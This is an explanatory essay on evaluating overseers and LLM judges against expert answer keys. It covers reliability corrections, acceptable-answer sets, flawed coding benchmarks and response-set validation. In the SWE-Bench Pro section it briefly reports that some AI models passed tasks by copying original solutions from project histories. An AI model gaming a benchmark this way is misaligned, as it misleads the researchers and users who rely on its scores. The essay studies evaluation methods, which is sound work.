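Suppose the overseer's marks correlate 0.85 with the expert's, and reliability is still 0.64. The correction gives 0.85 / 0.8 = 1.06, but no correlation can exceed 1.

With few essays, chance could easily produce this result. The reliability estimate may also be too low for this expert. If the first expert is more careful than the second, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.51, their marks will still correlate at 0.64. The right divisor for the first expert would then be √0.80, which gives 0.95.

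The most important explanation here is that the overseer may be predicting part of what the theory calls the expert's error. In the earlier breakdown, an overseer who knew both the true scores and the expert's personal reading could reach a correlation of √0.84, or 0.92, so 0.85 is possible. The value of 1.06 shows only that at least one input or assumption is wrong. Researchers could find out which by having the first expert re-mark some essays and bringing in a third expert.

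In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker advises researchers to report corrected correlations above 1.0 as 1.0. This hides a useful warning sign, so it is better to report the uncapped value too. The second overseer's inflated 0.88 would raise no suspicion because it is below 1.0.

### Why reliability can't go into an accuracy formula

Reliability depends on how much the items differ from one another, as well as on how often experts make mistakes. Dividing measured accuracy by the square root of reliability, as if that were its ceiling, therefore doesn't correct for expert mistakes alone.

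Suppose two experts and an overseer check solutions for flaws, and all three make mistakes independently. Each expert is right 95% of the time on both flawed and sound solutions, and the overseer matches one expert's verdicts 90% of the time.

| Solutions that contain a flaw | Expert accuracy | Reliability | 90% divided by √reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.81 | 100% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.61 | 116% |
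| 2% | 95% | 0.25 | 180% |

A perfect overseer would match the expert 95% of the time in every row. The correction for misclassified labels puts the overseer's true accuracy at 94% in every row. Reliability falls as flaws become rarer because there are fewer real differences between solutions for the experts to agree on.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a similar effect with a different reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

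Correlations also don't measure how strict an overseer is overall. An overseer who marks every essay 3 points too low has a perfect correlation with the expert but never gives the right mark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's total scores correlated 0.92 with the correct totals, although the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and refused credit for only 0.1% of those that were present. If answers needed six points to pass, 10% of its pass-or-fail decisions would be wrong.

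Such biases can matter even when agreement looks excellent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that judges that score high on standard reliability measures can still produce many false positives in statistical tests, and that this risk can be greatest when reliability is high.

### Hardy's study of classroom teaching

In *All that Glitters*, Michael Hardy (2025) tried the correction on data where even trained experts agreed poorly. The data were ratings of mathematics lessons from about 300 fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms in the United States. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. They watched videos of the lessons and scored each seven-and-a-half-minute segment on 13 aspects of the teaching, using a three-point scale.

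Hardy compared them with two families of AI models that read transcripts of the lessons. One was a GPT model prompted in three different ways, with no training on the task. The other was a set of five *encoders*, smaller models trained on the experts' ratings. The next table covers the four aspects that both families rated. Its first three numeric columns are rank correlations with a randomly chosen expert.

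| Aspect of teaching | Another expert | Encoders | GPT models | Experts' reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Precision of mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Help with students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

As in Richie and colleagues' simulations, the models trained on experts' ratings agreed with experts more than experts agreed with one another.

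The reliabilities look low partly because they measure something narrower than agreement about a lesson. Hardy used *generalizability theory*, an extension of classical test theory that divides the variation in scores among several sources. The coefficient in the table is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between teachers, after excluding variation from raters' overall strictness. For explanations, differences between teachers accounted for 11.7% of the variation, differences between lessons by the same teacher for 21.3%, and raters' strictness for 22.0%. Excluding strictness leaves 78%, and 11.7 divided by 78 is 0.15.

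This treats the difference between a teacher's good and bad lessons as error, which is right for evaluating teachers. In a study of oversight, we usually want to know whether the overseer judged a particular piece of work correctly. If we count differences between lessons as real, reliability rises to 33 / 78, or 0.42. We would then correct an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.46 instead of 0.77, so choosing the wrong reliability could make a mediocre overseer look good.

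#### What the correction found

Hardy used the two-sided correction, and correlated an expert's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher, so that an odd feature of a single lesson couldn't skew both ratings. The expert and the model can still share a bias about the teacher. Hardy warns that if the raters are biased on average, a model trained on their ratings will be too. The correction would then count the shared bias as agreement about the quality of teaching.

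Between experts, the corrected correlation was 1.0 on all four aspects. Hardy takes this to mean that the scores of infinitely many experts would converge, but adds that a value of 1.0 doesn't imply a perfect correlation and can be a sign that errors aren't random. The result is weak evidence that experts share one standard. Expert reliability is estimated from how consistently experts rate the same teachers, so dividing the correlation between experts by that reliability should give something close to 1. The averages of very large panels also converge even when experts hold two incompatible readings, as the Thai examiners did.

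The corrected correlations stayed low for the GPT models, which suggests that unreliable experts weren't the main reason for the models' poor results. The encoders mostly agreed with the experts after correction, but on teachers' explanations the encoders' estimated reliability was zero, so the correction would have required dividing by zero.

Hardy suspects that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings but aren't specific to good explanations. The transcripts didn't show who was speaking, so the encoders would have had difficulty distinguishing a teacher's explanation from a student's. However, a reliability of zero shows only that the encoders' ratings didn't capture lasting differences between teachers. The ratings could still have tracked the quality of individual lessons.

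The two-sided correction magnifies small errors when reliabilities are this low. On help with students' errors, the experts' reliability was 0.13 and the encoders' was 0.10, so the correction multiplies the observed correlation by almost 9. An error of 0.02 in that correlation becomes 0.18.

### Objections from psychometrics

Psychologists have long known about this instability. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* tests the correction in a simulation of tasks that measure how well people suppress automatic responses. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though the simulated data fitted the formula's assumptions well.

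One reply is to keep the correction and report its uncertainty. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. In the one-sided case, with observed correlation *c*, reliability *r*, and standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ for each, the variance of the corrected correlation is approximately:

*s*₁² / *r* + *c*²*s*₂² / (4*r*³)

For the 100 essays in the first example, this gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.92 around the corrected 0.75. If reliability were 0.15 instead of 0.64, the interval around the same corrected value would run from about 0.08 to 1.42, which is practically useless. The formula requires independent estimates of the correlation and the reliability. Researchers who have only published summaries must also assume that scores are normally distributed, but the scores won't be if experts split into a strict group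 and a lenient one.

Researchers may also not know which reliability to use, because it depends on how the ratings are grouped. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audits model judges by comparing their scores with workers' ratings. When the audit split the raters into random halves and averaged each half's ratings by occupation, the two sets of averages correlated at only 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.093 for all the raters together, so even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate with the average ratings at only about 0.30. Grouping occupations into broader families raised reliability to 0.731, which would raise the expected correlation to about 0.85.

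The audit reports an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the 0.049 estimate, which puts the limit for occupations anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. A judge with an observed correlation of 0.15 could therefore have a corrected value anywhere from 0.37 to 1.07. The audit rightly says that 0.30 isn't a universal limit, partly because its estimate mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks they rated.

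Underestimating reliability always makes the corrected value too high. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* had this problem when it switched from seven psychological scales to 16 shorter subscales. The reliability estimates for the subscales were too low, so the correction raised the human correlations too much.

Schumacker also relays warnings from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who wrote in 1996 that disattenuation doesn't improve the scores or their predictive power, and is no substitute for precise measurement. The uncorrected 0.60 is the right figure for how well an overseer will predict a single expert's future marks. Muchinsky also thought that corrected correlations were unsuitable for hypothesis tests and not directly comparable with uncorrected ones. The newer standard error partly resolves the objection about tests, at least when reliability is reasonably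 high.

Muchinsky did see one good use for the correction, which is to tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two sets of scores are unrelated. Hardy's result for the GPT models is an example. For an overseer with a correlation of 0.60, paying two more experts to mark the essays is usually better than relying on a large correction. It would also give researchers a chance to notice that the experts disagree about what the marks are for.

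## What happens if any defensible answer counts as correct?

Corrections based on a ceiling or on reliability adjust an overseer's total score but leave individual verdicts unchanged. Researchers can instead mark each item against a set of acceptable answers rather than a single reference answer. If each set contains every defensible answer and no others, the score measures defensible-answer accuracy directly, so nobody has to estimate a match rate. Such sets are hard to build, but we assume for now that we have them.

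*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. A marking scheme could give full credit for either date, or more credit for the date that more experts choose. It could also require overseers to say what they take "came out" to mean, and accept only the date that fits that meaning.

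### Full credit for any acceptable answer

For more than a decade, researchers have tested image-recognition models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each of the 50,000 photographs in its validation set has one label, even if it shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) replaced the single label on each ImageNet photograph with a set of labels. Six models proposed labels for each photograph. If any proposal differed from the original label, five people judged each proposed label. A model's answer counted as correct if it was in the photograph's set.

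The new labels showed that leading models had partly learned to predict arbitrary choices in the old ones. Most photographs in the "desktop computer" category, for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the acceptable labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. Predicting these choices is the same skill as working out how a key-writer read each item, and it does not raise a model's score when any acceptable label counts. Among the more accurate half of the models, an extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with only about half a point on the new ones, compared with 0.86 points among the less accurate half.

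Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same photographs from scratch. They found that 33.3% had more than one valid label, and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

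The more generous rule barely helped EVA-02. The published figures imply that EVA-02 had repeated the original mistake on at least a third of the 4,150 photographs that were mislabelled but did belong in some category, which is too many to be chance with 1,000 categories. Relabelling removed the credit for these answers, which offset almost all of EVA-02's gains elsewhere. Acceptable-answer sets therefore correct reference errors as well as ambiguity, and they can lower an overseer's score if the overseer makes the same mistakes as the original reference answers.

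Volkov and colleagues warn that accuracy under this permissive rule isn't comparable with the single-label accuracy researchers have reported for years. They also tested most of the models on cropped photographs that each contained one labelled object, and scores fell by about 10 to 14 points. Cropping removes context that helps with recognition, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the stricter rule.

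*AmbigQA* applies the idea to questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to 14,042 of them, and more than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. Min and colleagues then set a stricter standard than giving one acceptable answer, because they wanted systems to find them all. Their score combines *precision*, the share of a system's answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of the right answers that it finds:

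F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that gives only the cinema date for the Harry Potter film has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is 67%. A system that lists four dates, two of them right, also gets 67%. If any acceptable answer earned full credit and wrong ones carried no penalty, a system would do best by listing every date that seemed possible. Studies that use the permissive rule therefore have to limit overseers to one answer.

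Some questions, such as a request for gift ideas, are clear but have too many good answers to list. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), which tests how well systems detect ambiguous questions, leaves such questions out of its scores for answer quality because no finite set of answers could cover them. The same problem affects most oversight of long documents, where researchers can at best list the requirements that any good document would meet.

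### Credit in proportion to expert support

Medical educators have long used a scoring rule that depends on how many experts gave each answer. In a *script concordance test*, an examinee reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then receives a new piece of information. The examinee rates how the information affects that option on a scale from −2 (much less likely or suitable) to +2 (much more so), where 0 means no effect. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions individually. For each answer:

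credit = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most common answer

*Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, which describes a test for urologists, gives the example of ten panellists who split 6, 3 and 1 across three answers. The table compares the credit for each answer in that example with the credit under two other rules.

| Answer | Panellists | Only the most common answer counts | Any panellist's answer counts | Proportional credit |
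|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average for another such expert* | | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 |
| *Average for a random guess* | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Proportional credit is a compromise. The panellist who chose 0 may have made a mistake, and accepting every panellist's answer would give that mistake full credit. But if all three answers are defensible, a competent expert still loses 23% of the credit on average under proportional scoring. A vote count also can't show whether the lone panellist noticed something the other nine missed. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a test with a panel of 13 geriatricians, accurately describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an external standard.

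Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, concluded that this kind of scoring "cannot be recommended". They objected, among other things, that it makes the key logically inconsistent. If a panel splits five to five between −1 and +1, examinees get full credit for thinking the new information counts against the diagnosis or for thinking it counts in favour, but nothing for thinking it makes no difference.

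They also found that most studies of the tests' reliability did not account for differences between panels, between panellists, or between one panellist's answers on different days. A different panel could have produced a different answer key. Classical test theory has problems with ambiguity, but it at least requires researchers to estimate this kind of error.

The most damaging criticism is that the scoring favours examinees who avoid extreme answers. Panellists choose −2 and +2 less often than the middle of the scale, so those answers earn less credit on average. When Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed the results of one test, they found that an examinee who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees. That test had a panel of only eight, and answering 0 throughout works less well on tests with larger panels, though still much better than random guessing.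 *Script Concordance Tests*, a set of guidelines for writing such tests, gives the proportional rule as the usual method but says that experts still debate how best to score them.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested language models on 750 script concordance questions in 2025. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents, and attributes this to overconfidence. A model that favours −2 and +2 may be overconfident, but the scoring penalises extreme answers whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it appears.

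### When the experts' preference is itself uncertain

A small panel may leave it unclear which answer most experts would favour. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied this problem using photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists looked at each case and ranked the likeliest of 419 conditions. Earlier researchers had combined the rankings into a single top diagnosis and scored AI systems against it. Stutz and colleagues instead calculated *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*, as follows:

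1. A statistical model uses the dermatologists' rankings to generate many possible versions of how much support each condition deserves.
2. In each version, the condition with the most support becomes the reference answer.
3. The AI system's credit for the case is the share of versions in which its predictions include that condition.
4. The average credit over all cases is the system's score.

In one case, the six dermatologists' rankings mostly favoured hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One AI system included hemangioma but not melanoma in its three suggestions and received 0.70 credit, while another suggested both and received full credit. A different statistical model changed the credits to 0.52 and 0.99. Over the whole test set, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the least and most favourable versions.

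Researchers also have to decide how much to trust the dermatologists. Lower trust makes the versions differ more and tends to reduce the systems' scores. The data don't determine which level of trust to use, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of levels.

The method adjusts for having too few experts, which is different from giving credit for every defensible answer. Suppose that 60% of a panel favours one of two answers and 40% the other. In a simple version of the model that initially weights both answers equally, the credit each answer gets depends on the size of the panel.

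| Panel | Credit for the majority's answer | Credit for the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Adding experts makes it clearer which answer is more popular, and the minority's answer loses nearly all its credit even if it is still just as defensible. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As a partial remedy, they tested whether a system's top two or three conditions matched the experts' top two or three. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four systems they compared changed.

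For skin conditions, as for the dental X-rays, it may be right to give the minority's answer no credit, because the patient has a particular disease. Accepting both diagnoses makes sense only if the question is which conditions a doctor should consider based on the photograph.

### Tests that stand in for a specification

In programming benchmarks, the reference is usually a set of automated tests. A task may have hundreds of correct solutions, and the tests should accept all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, falls short of this standard. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

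An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1% of the public tasks). Most faults were of four kinds.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
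|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of implementation that the prompt doesn't mention | Good solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer | Good solutions fail |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Solutions that follow the prompt fail |
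| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt asked for one space but whose hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Accepting any defensible solution would fix the first three faults in the table but not low-coverage tests, which need to be stricter. OpenAI gives a separate figure only for low coverage. It was the engineers' most common choice of main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the figure from the investigation by agents was 4.1%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 25% and 23% of tasks, respectively, whose main fault probably causes good solutions to fail. The two reviews' figures are therefore much closer for tests that reject good work than for tests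 that accept bad work.

The best models' scores had reached 80.3%. If a quarter of the tasks failed every solution that merely followed the prompt, a model that did no more than that could score at most 75%, so some models must have passed some of these tasks anyway. They may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, happened to write a solution that fit, or remembered or copied the original solution. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from projects' histories.

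*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common fault was lenient tests. One task was to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task had the opposite problem. Its tests required a bug that made an operator meaning "is not one of" behave like "is one of".

The difference from OpenAI's findings may come from how each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help find tests that reject sound work but not tests that accept incomplete work, because a solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks that the filter flagged, so its figure for low coverage is probably an underestimate.

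An earlier OpenAI audit found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's merge study. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, many task descriptions in the original SWE-bench allowed several valid interpretations while the tests covered only one. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out such tasks, with three experts reviewing each problem. Blockchain News' *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks still had serious faults, including 35.5% with overly strict tests and 18.8% with tests for functions the description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models couldn't solve consistently, so the overall rate is probably lower. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

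### How wider sets reward guessing

If two of four options are defensible on a fifth of the items, and only one on the rest, a random guesser's expected score rises from 25% to:

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%

Researchers can subtract the effect of guessing. If *g* is the score that a random guesser would be expected to get:

chance-corrected score = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

The corrected score is 0% for someone who guesses on every item and 100% for someone who is always right. Suppose an overseer knows the answer to 60% of the items and guesses on the rest. The overseer would score 70% if every item had one defensible answer, and scores 72% with the wider sets of defensible answers. The corrected score is 60% in both cases if *g*, the chance of guessing correctly, is set to 25% for the original items and 30% for the wider sets. Using 25% for both would raise the corrected score for the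 wider sets to 63%.

The correction assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random. They will do better than chance if they can rule out a bad option, and worse if they fall for a tempting wrong answer. Guessing also matters less when there are many options. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accepting three labels instead of one raises a guesser's chance of being correct only from 0.1% to 0.3%, so lucky guesses add little to measured accuracy even under the permissive rule.

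The cost is highest on two-option items, since nobody can get an ambiguous one wrong. With *u* as the share of ambiguous items and *V*₁ as accuracy on clear ones, the overseer scores (1 − *u*)*V*₁ + *u*, and a coin-flipper scores (1 − *u*)/2 + *u*. Putting these into the formula gives:

chance-corrected score = (1 − *u*)(*V*₁ − ½) / ((1 − *u*)/2) = 2*V*₁ − 1

The result no longer depends on the share of ambiguous items, because chance correction removes everything they added to the score. It is therefore simpler to drop them and report accuracy on the clear items. Keeping them also makes the score look more precise than it is. In the earlier example, with 20 ambiguous items out of 100 and a score of 92%, the 95% interval appears to be about 5 points either way, but it is about 7 points when calculated from the 80 clear items alone.

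*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little can be learned from items that divide experts. In its chest X-ray data, five radiologists voted on whether each X-ray showed a given problem, and three others gave their own verdicts. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when the vote was three to two, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

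Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is safer than discarding every item with a divided vote, because radiologists may disagree about a difficult X-ray even when it has only one right answer. Researchers should drop a two-option item only if they have reason to think both answers are defensible.

### Holding overseers to their own reading

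Asking overseers to state their reading solves much of the guessing problem. *AmbigQA* similarly required systems to rewrite the question for each answer so that no other answer would fit. One of its questions asks in which season of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. If any acceptable answer counts, "season 5" is marked correct even from someone who says they mean the legal wedding, for which the correct answer is season 7.

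To score an answer, Min and colleagues first checked that it was in the set, then multiplied the credit by the similarity between the system's rewritten question and the annotators' version. Two questions can share most of their words and still mean different things, so one of the similarity measures compares only the words that each rewrite adds or removes. Suppose the original question is "Who made the play *The Crucible*?", the annotators changed "made" to "wrote", and the system added "in 2012" instead. The rewrites look alike but share no changes, so the score is zero.

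If each reading makes only one of four options correct, an overseer who picks a reading and then guesses is right 25% of the time, the same as on a clear item. Two-option items also become useful again. In the memory leak report example, the expert considered anything the user already knew irrelevant. An overseer who adopts this strict reading but doesn't flag the paragraph about general memory management has made a mistake, even though someone with a broader reading could defend leaving it unflagged.

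Accepting any defensible answer works best if overseers say how they interpret the question before they answer it. Otherwise, they can pick whichever interpretation justifies the answer they already gave. Even then, they might choose the easiest interpretation, and somebody has to judge whether their interpretation is reasonable.

### When the user meant something else

A defensible reading of a question can still be the wrong one for the person who asked. Suppose a user wants to know when the public could first see the Harry Potter film. If an overseer approves an AI system's answer of 4 November, the date of the premiere, the user has received the wrong date, however reasonable the interpretation. On this view, the reference should record what the user meant, and an overseer who misses it deserves to lose credit.

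Whether that is fair depends on what the overseer could have known. If the rest of the conversation makes the user's meaning clear, the other reading is no longer reasonable and its answer doesn't belong in the set. OpenAI applied this principle in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro by giving the investigating agents access to each project's code, so they could separate ambiguity that nearby code would resolve from requirements nobody could infer. If nothing reveals what the user meant, two equally careful overseers may choose different readings, and only luck determines which one gets credit.

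Overseers can sometimes ask what the user means, however. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with its possible answers and a question that would help identify the one the user wants. An overseer who could have asked and didn't has arguably failed, even if the answer is defensible. In the study of product requirement documents by Zhou and colleagues, the purpose of the method was to draw out the user's wishes, so accepting any reasonable document would not have tested whether it did.

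Clarifying questions are hard to score when the request is extremely vague. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* found that the reference clarifications for a question like "Who won?" amounted to generic requests for more detail, which were too uninformative to score against.

If overseers can't ask for clarification, researchers can report both the share of answers that are defensible and the share that match the key. In an earlier example, these were 90% and 81%. If the key records what real users meant, the 9-point difference is the share of users who got a good answer to a question they weren't asking. Those users would care about that, even though it isn't evidence of poor judgment. But most answer keys record how an expert or a question writer happened to read the item, so there is no user whose wishes the overseer could have missed.

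## Who decides which answers are defensible?

Scoring an overseer against a set of acceptable answers only works if the set is right. To build the set, researchers can ask experts to list every option they find reasonable, or accept any option that enough experts choose. They can also ask experts to review the overseer's answers that differ from the key. The same overseer can get quite different scores depending on the procedure.

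### Asking for every reasonable option

In a *forced choice*, a rater must pick one option even if several seem reasonable. A *response set* contains every option the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied what goes wrong when researchers check model judges against people's forced choices instead of their response sets.

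An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how a rater's opinion becomes a single recorded answer. It starts from the rater's *stable* response set, the options the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. A mistake, such as overlooking an interpretation, can change this set. If the set still contains several options, the rater must then choose one.

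Suppose 100 experts judge whether a paragraph is relevant. On careful reflection, 40 would accept only "relevant", 30 only "irrelevant", and 30 would accept both. Ten of those who would accept both overlook the reading on which the paragraph is irrelevant. The other 20 notice both readings, and 15 of them pick "irrelevant" when forced to choose.

| | Only "relevant" | Only "irrelevant" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
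| Stable response sets | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Response sets after slips | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Forced choices | 55 | 45 | not possible |

The forced choices suggest that 45% of experts would accept "irrelevant", but the true figure is 60%. In matrix form:

forced-choice shares = *F* × *E* × *θ*

Here *θ* lists the share of experts with each stable set (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30). Each entry of the matrix *E* is the chance that an expert with a given stable set reports a given set after any slips. Each entry of *F* is the chance that an expert who would report a given set picks a given option when forced to choose.

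The model assumes that *E* and *F* are the same for all raters of an item, but real experts probably differ in how they break ties. For example, a British clinician who can see both the British and the American answer will tend to choose the British one.

#### Why forced choices can't reveal response sets

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices determine the distribution of response sets only when the task is *fully specified*, meaning that the rater has a separate option for every possible set. The next table shows why, using groups in which experts who accept both answers flip a coin to choose one.

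| Group | Only "relevant" | Only "irrelevant" | Both | Forced choices | Experts who would accept "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 to 45 | 45% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 to 45 | 60% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 to 45 | 90% |

Nobody could use forced choices to tell these groups apart, even knowing exactly how people break ties. The proof generalises this. Two experts who accept both answers and pick each half the time produce the same votes, on average, as one expert who accepts only "relevant" and one who accepts only "irrelevant", so researchers can swap one pair for the other without changing the expected totals. Asking more experts gives a more precise estimate of the 55–45 split but doesn't show which group they came from.

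The problem grows with the number of options. Four options allow 15 different response sets and five allow 31, but forced choices still give only the share of responses each option received.

One remedy is to specify the task fully, for example by adding a third option to a yes-or-no question for cases where both answers are reasonable. Another is to ask raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. If a study has already collected forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both formats on a small part of the data to estimate how often people who chose one option would also have accepted the other. In their experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing these rates exactly. That result depends on the experiments' assumption that the rates are the same for every item in a task. If 50 raters chose "no" and 30% of them would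 also have accepted "yes", the 95% interval around the 30% is still about 13 percentage points either way.

#### How the format changes which judge looks best

Suppose a website hides a comment if at least half of people find "toxic" a reasonable description of it. When people have to choose, 30% call a certain comment toxic, but 40% of the rest would accept that label too. In total, 58% find the label reasonable (30% plus 40% of 70%), so the site should hide the comment.

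Two models answer the same question many times in both formats. Each would also accept "toxic" in 10% of the cases where it chose "not toxic".

| | Chooses "toxic" | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 58% | Hide |
| Model A | 30% | 37% | Keep |
| Model B | 55% | 59.5% | Hide |

Model A matches people's forced choices perfectly but makes the wrong decision. Model B seems to disagree with people but is much closer to them on which answers they would accept. This happens because the models and the people break ties differently. If they broke ties the same way, the model that matched people's forced choices would also match their response sets.

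Guerdan and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they break ties. When models judged a summary "not fluent," some would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time.

They then tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. For each measure of agreement between people and models, they took the model that scored best and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter out and how well it estimated how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. The published version, which covers nine commercial models, reports that judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The first version reported 34%, based on five models and toxicity alone.

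The toxicity task used comments from the Civil Comments dataset. In one version of the study, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small was the best judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed 30% worse. The code documentation for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives an example where the best judge, o3-mini, comes fourth. The forced-choice ranking was not always wrong, though. On one task about whether a statement follows from a text, the same model was best both under a standard agreement measure and at estimating prevalence.

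GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest as a judge of summary fluency on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo made that estimate 28 percentage points worse, a difference that could make a mediocre summariser look good.

These results show that the choice of format can matter a great deal, but they are weaker evidence about how much it usually matters. The models answered in both formats, but the people had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by assuming that a fixed share of people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the models, but used the same share for every item in a task. They also assumed that nobody who chose the positive option would have accepted the negative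 one. For toxicity, they deliberately sampled contested comments.

The best forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets when the assumed share was below about 20 to 30%. These measures compare the whole distribution of people's votes with the distribution of the model's answers. Researchers who have only forced choices should probably use one of these measures, but the advice on which one has changed. An earlier version of the paper recommended one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the code's documentation recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

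#### Slips in response sets

Experts can still make mistakes when asked for response sets. An expert who sees only one reading of a question may tick a single option, and an impatient one may tick every option that isn't absurd. Guerdan and colleagues asked the models to select all options that "could reasonably apply", a looser standard than an expert would apply on careful reflection. Researchers could tighten the standard by asking experts to write down the reading that supports each option they tick.

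Collecting response sets may add only modest work. The code's documentation suggests that for yes-or-no questions they could even be easier than forced choices, because raters don't have to choose between two reasonable answers. Longer lists of options probably take more time. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover scores from 1 to 100 or open-ended reports.

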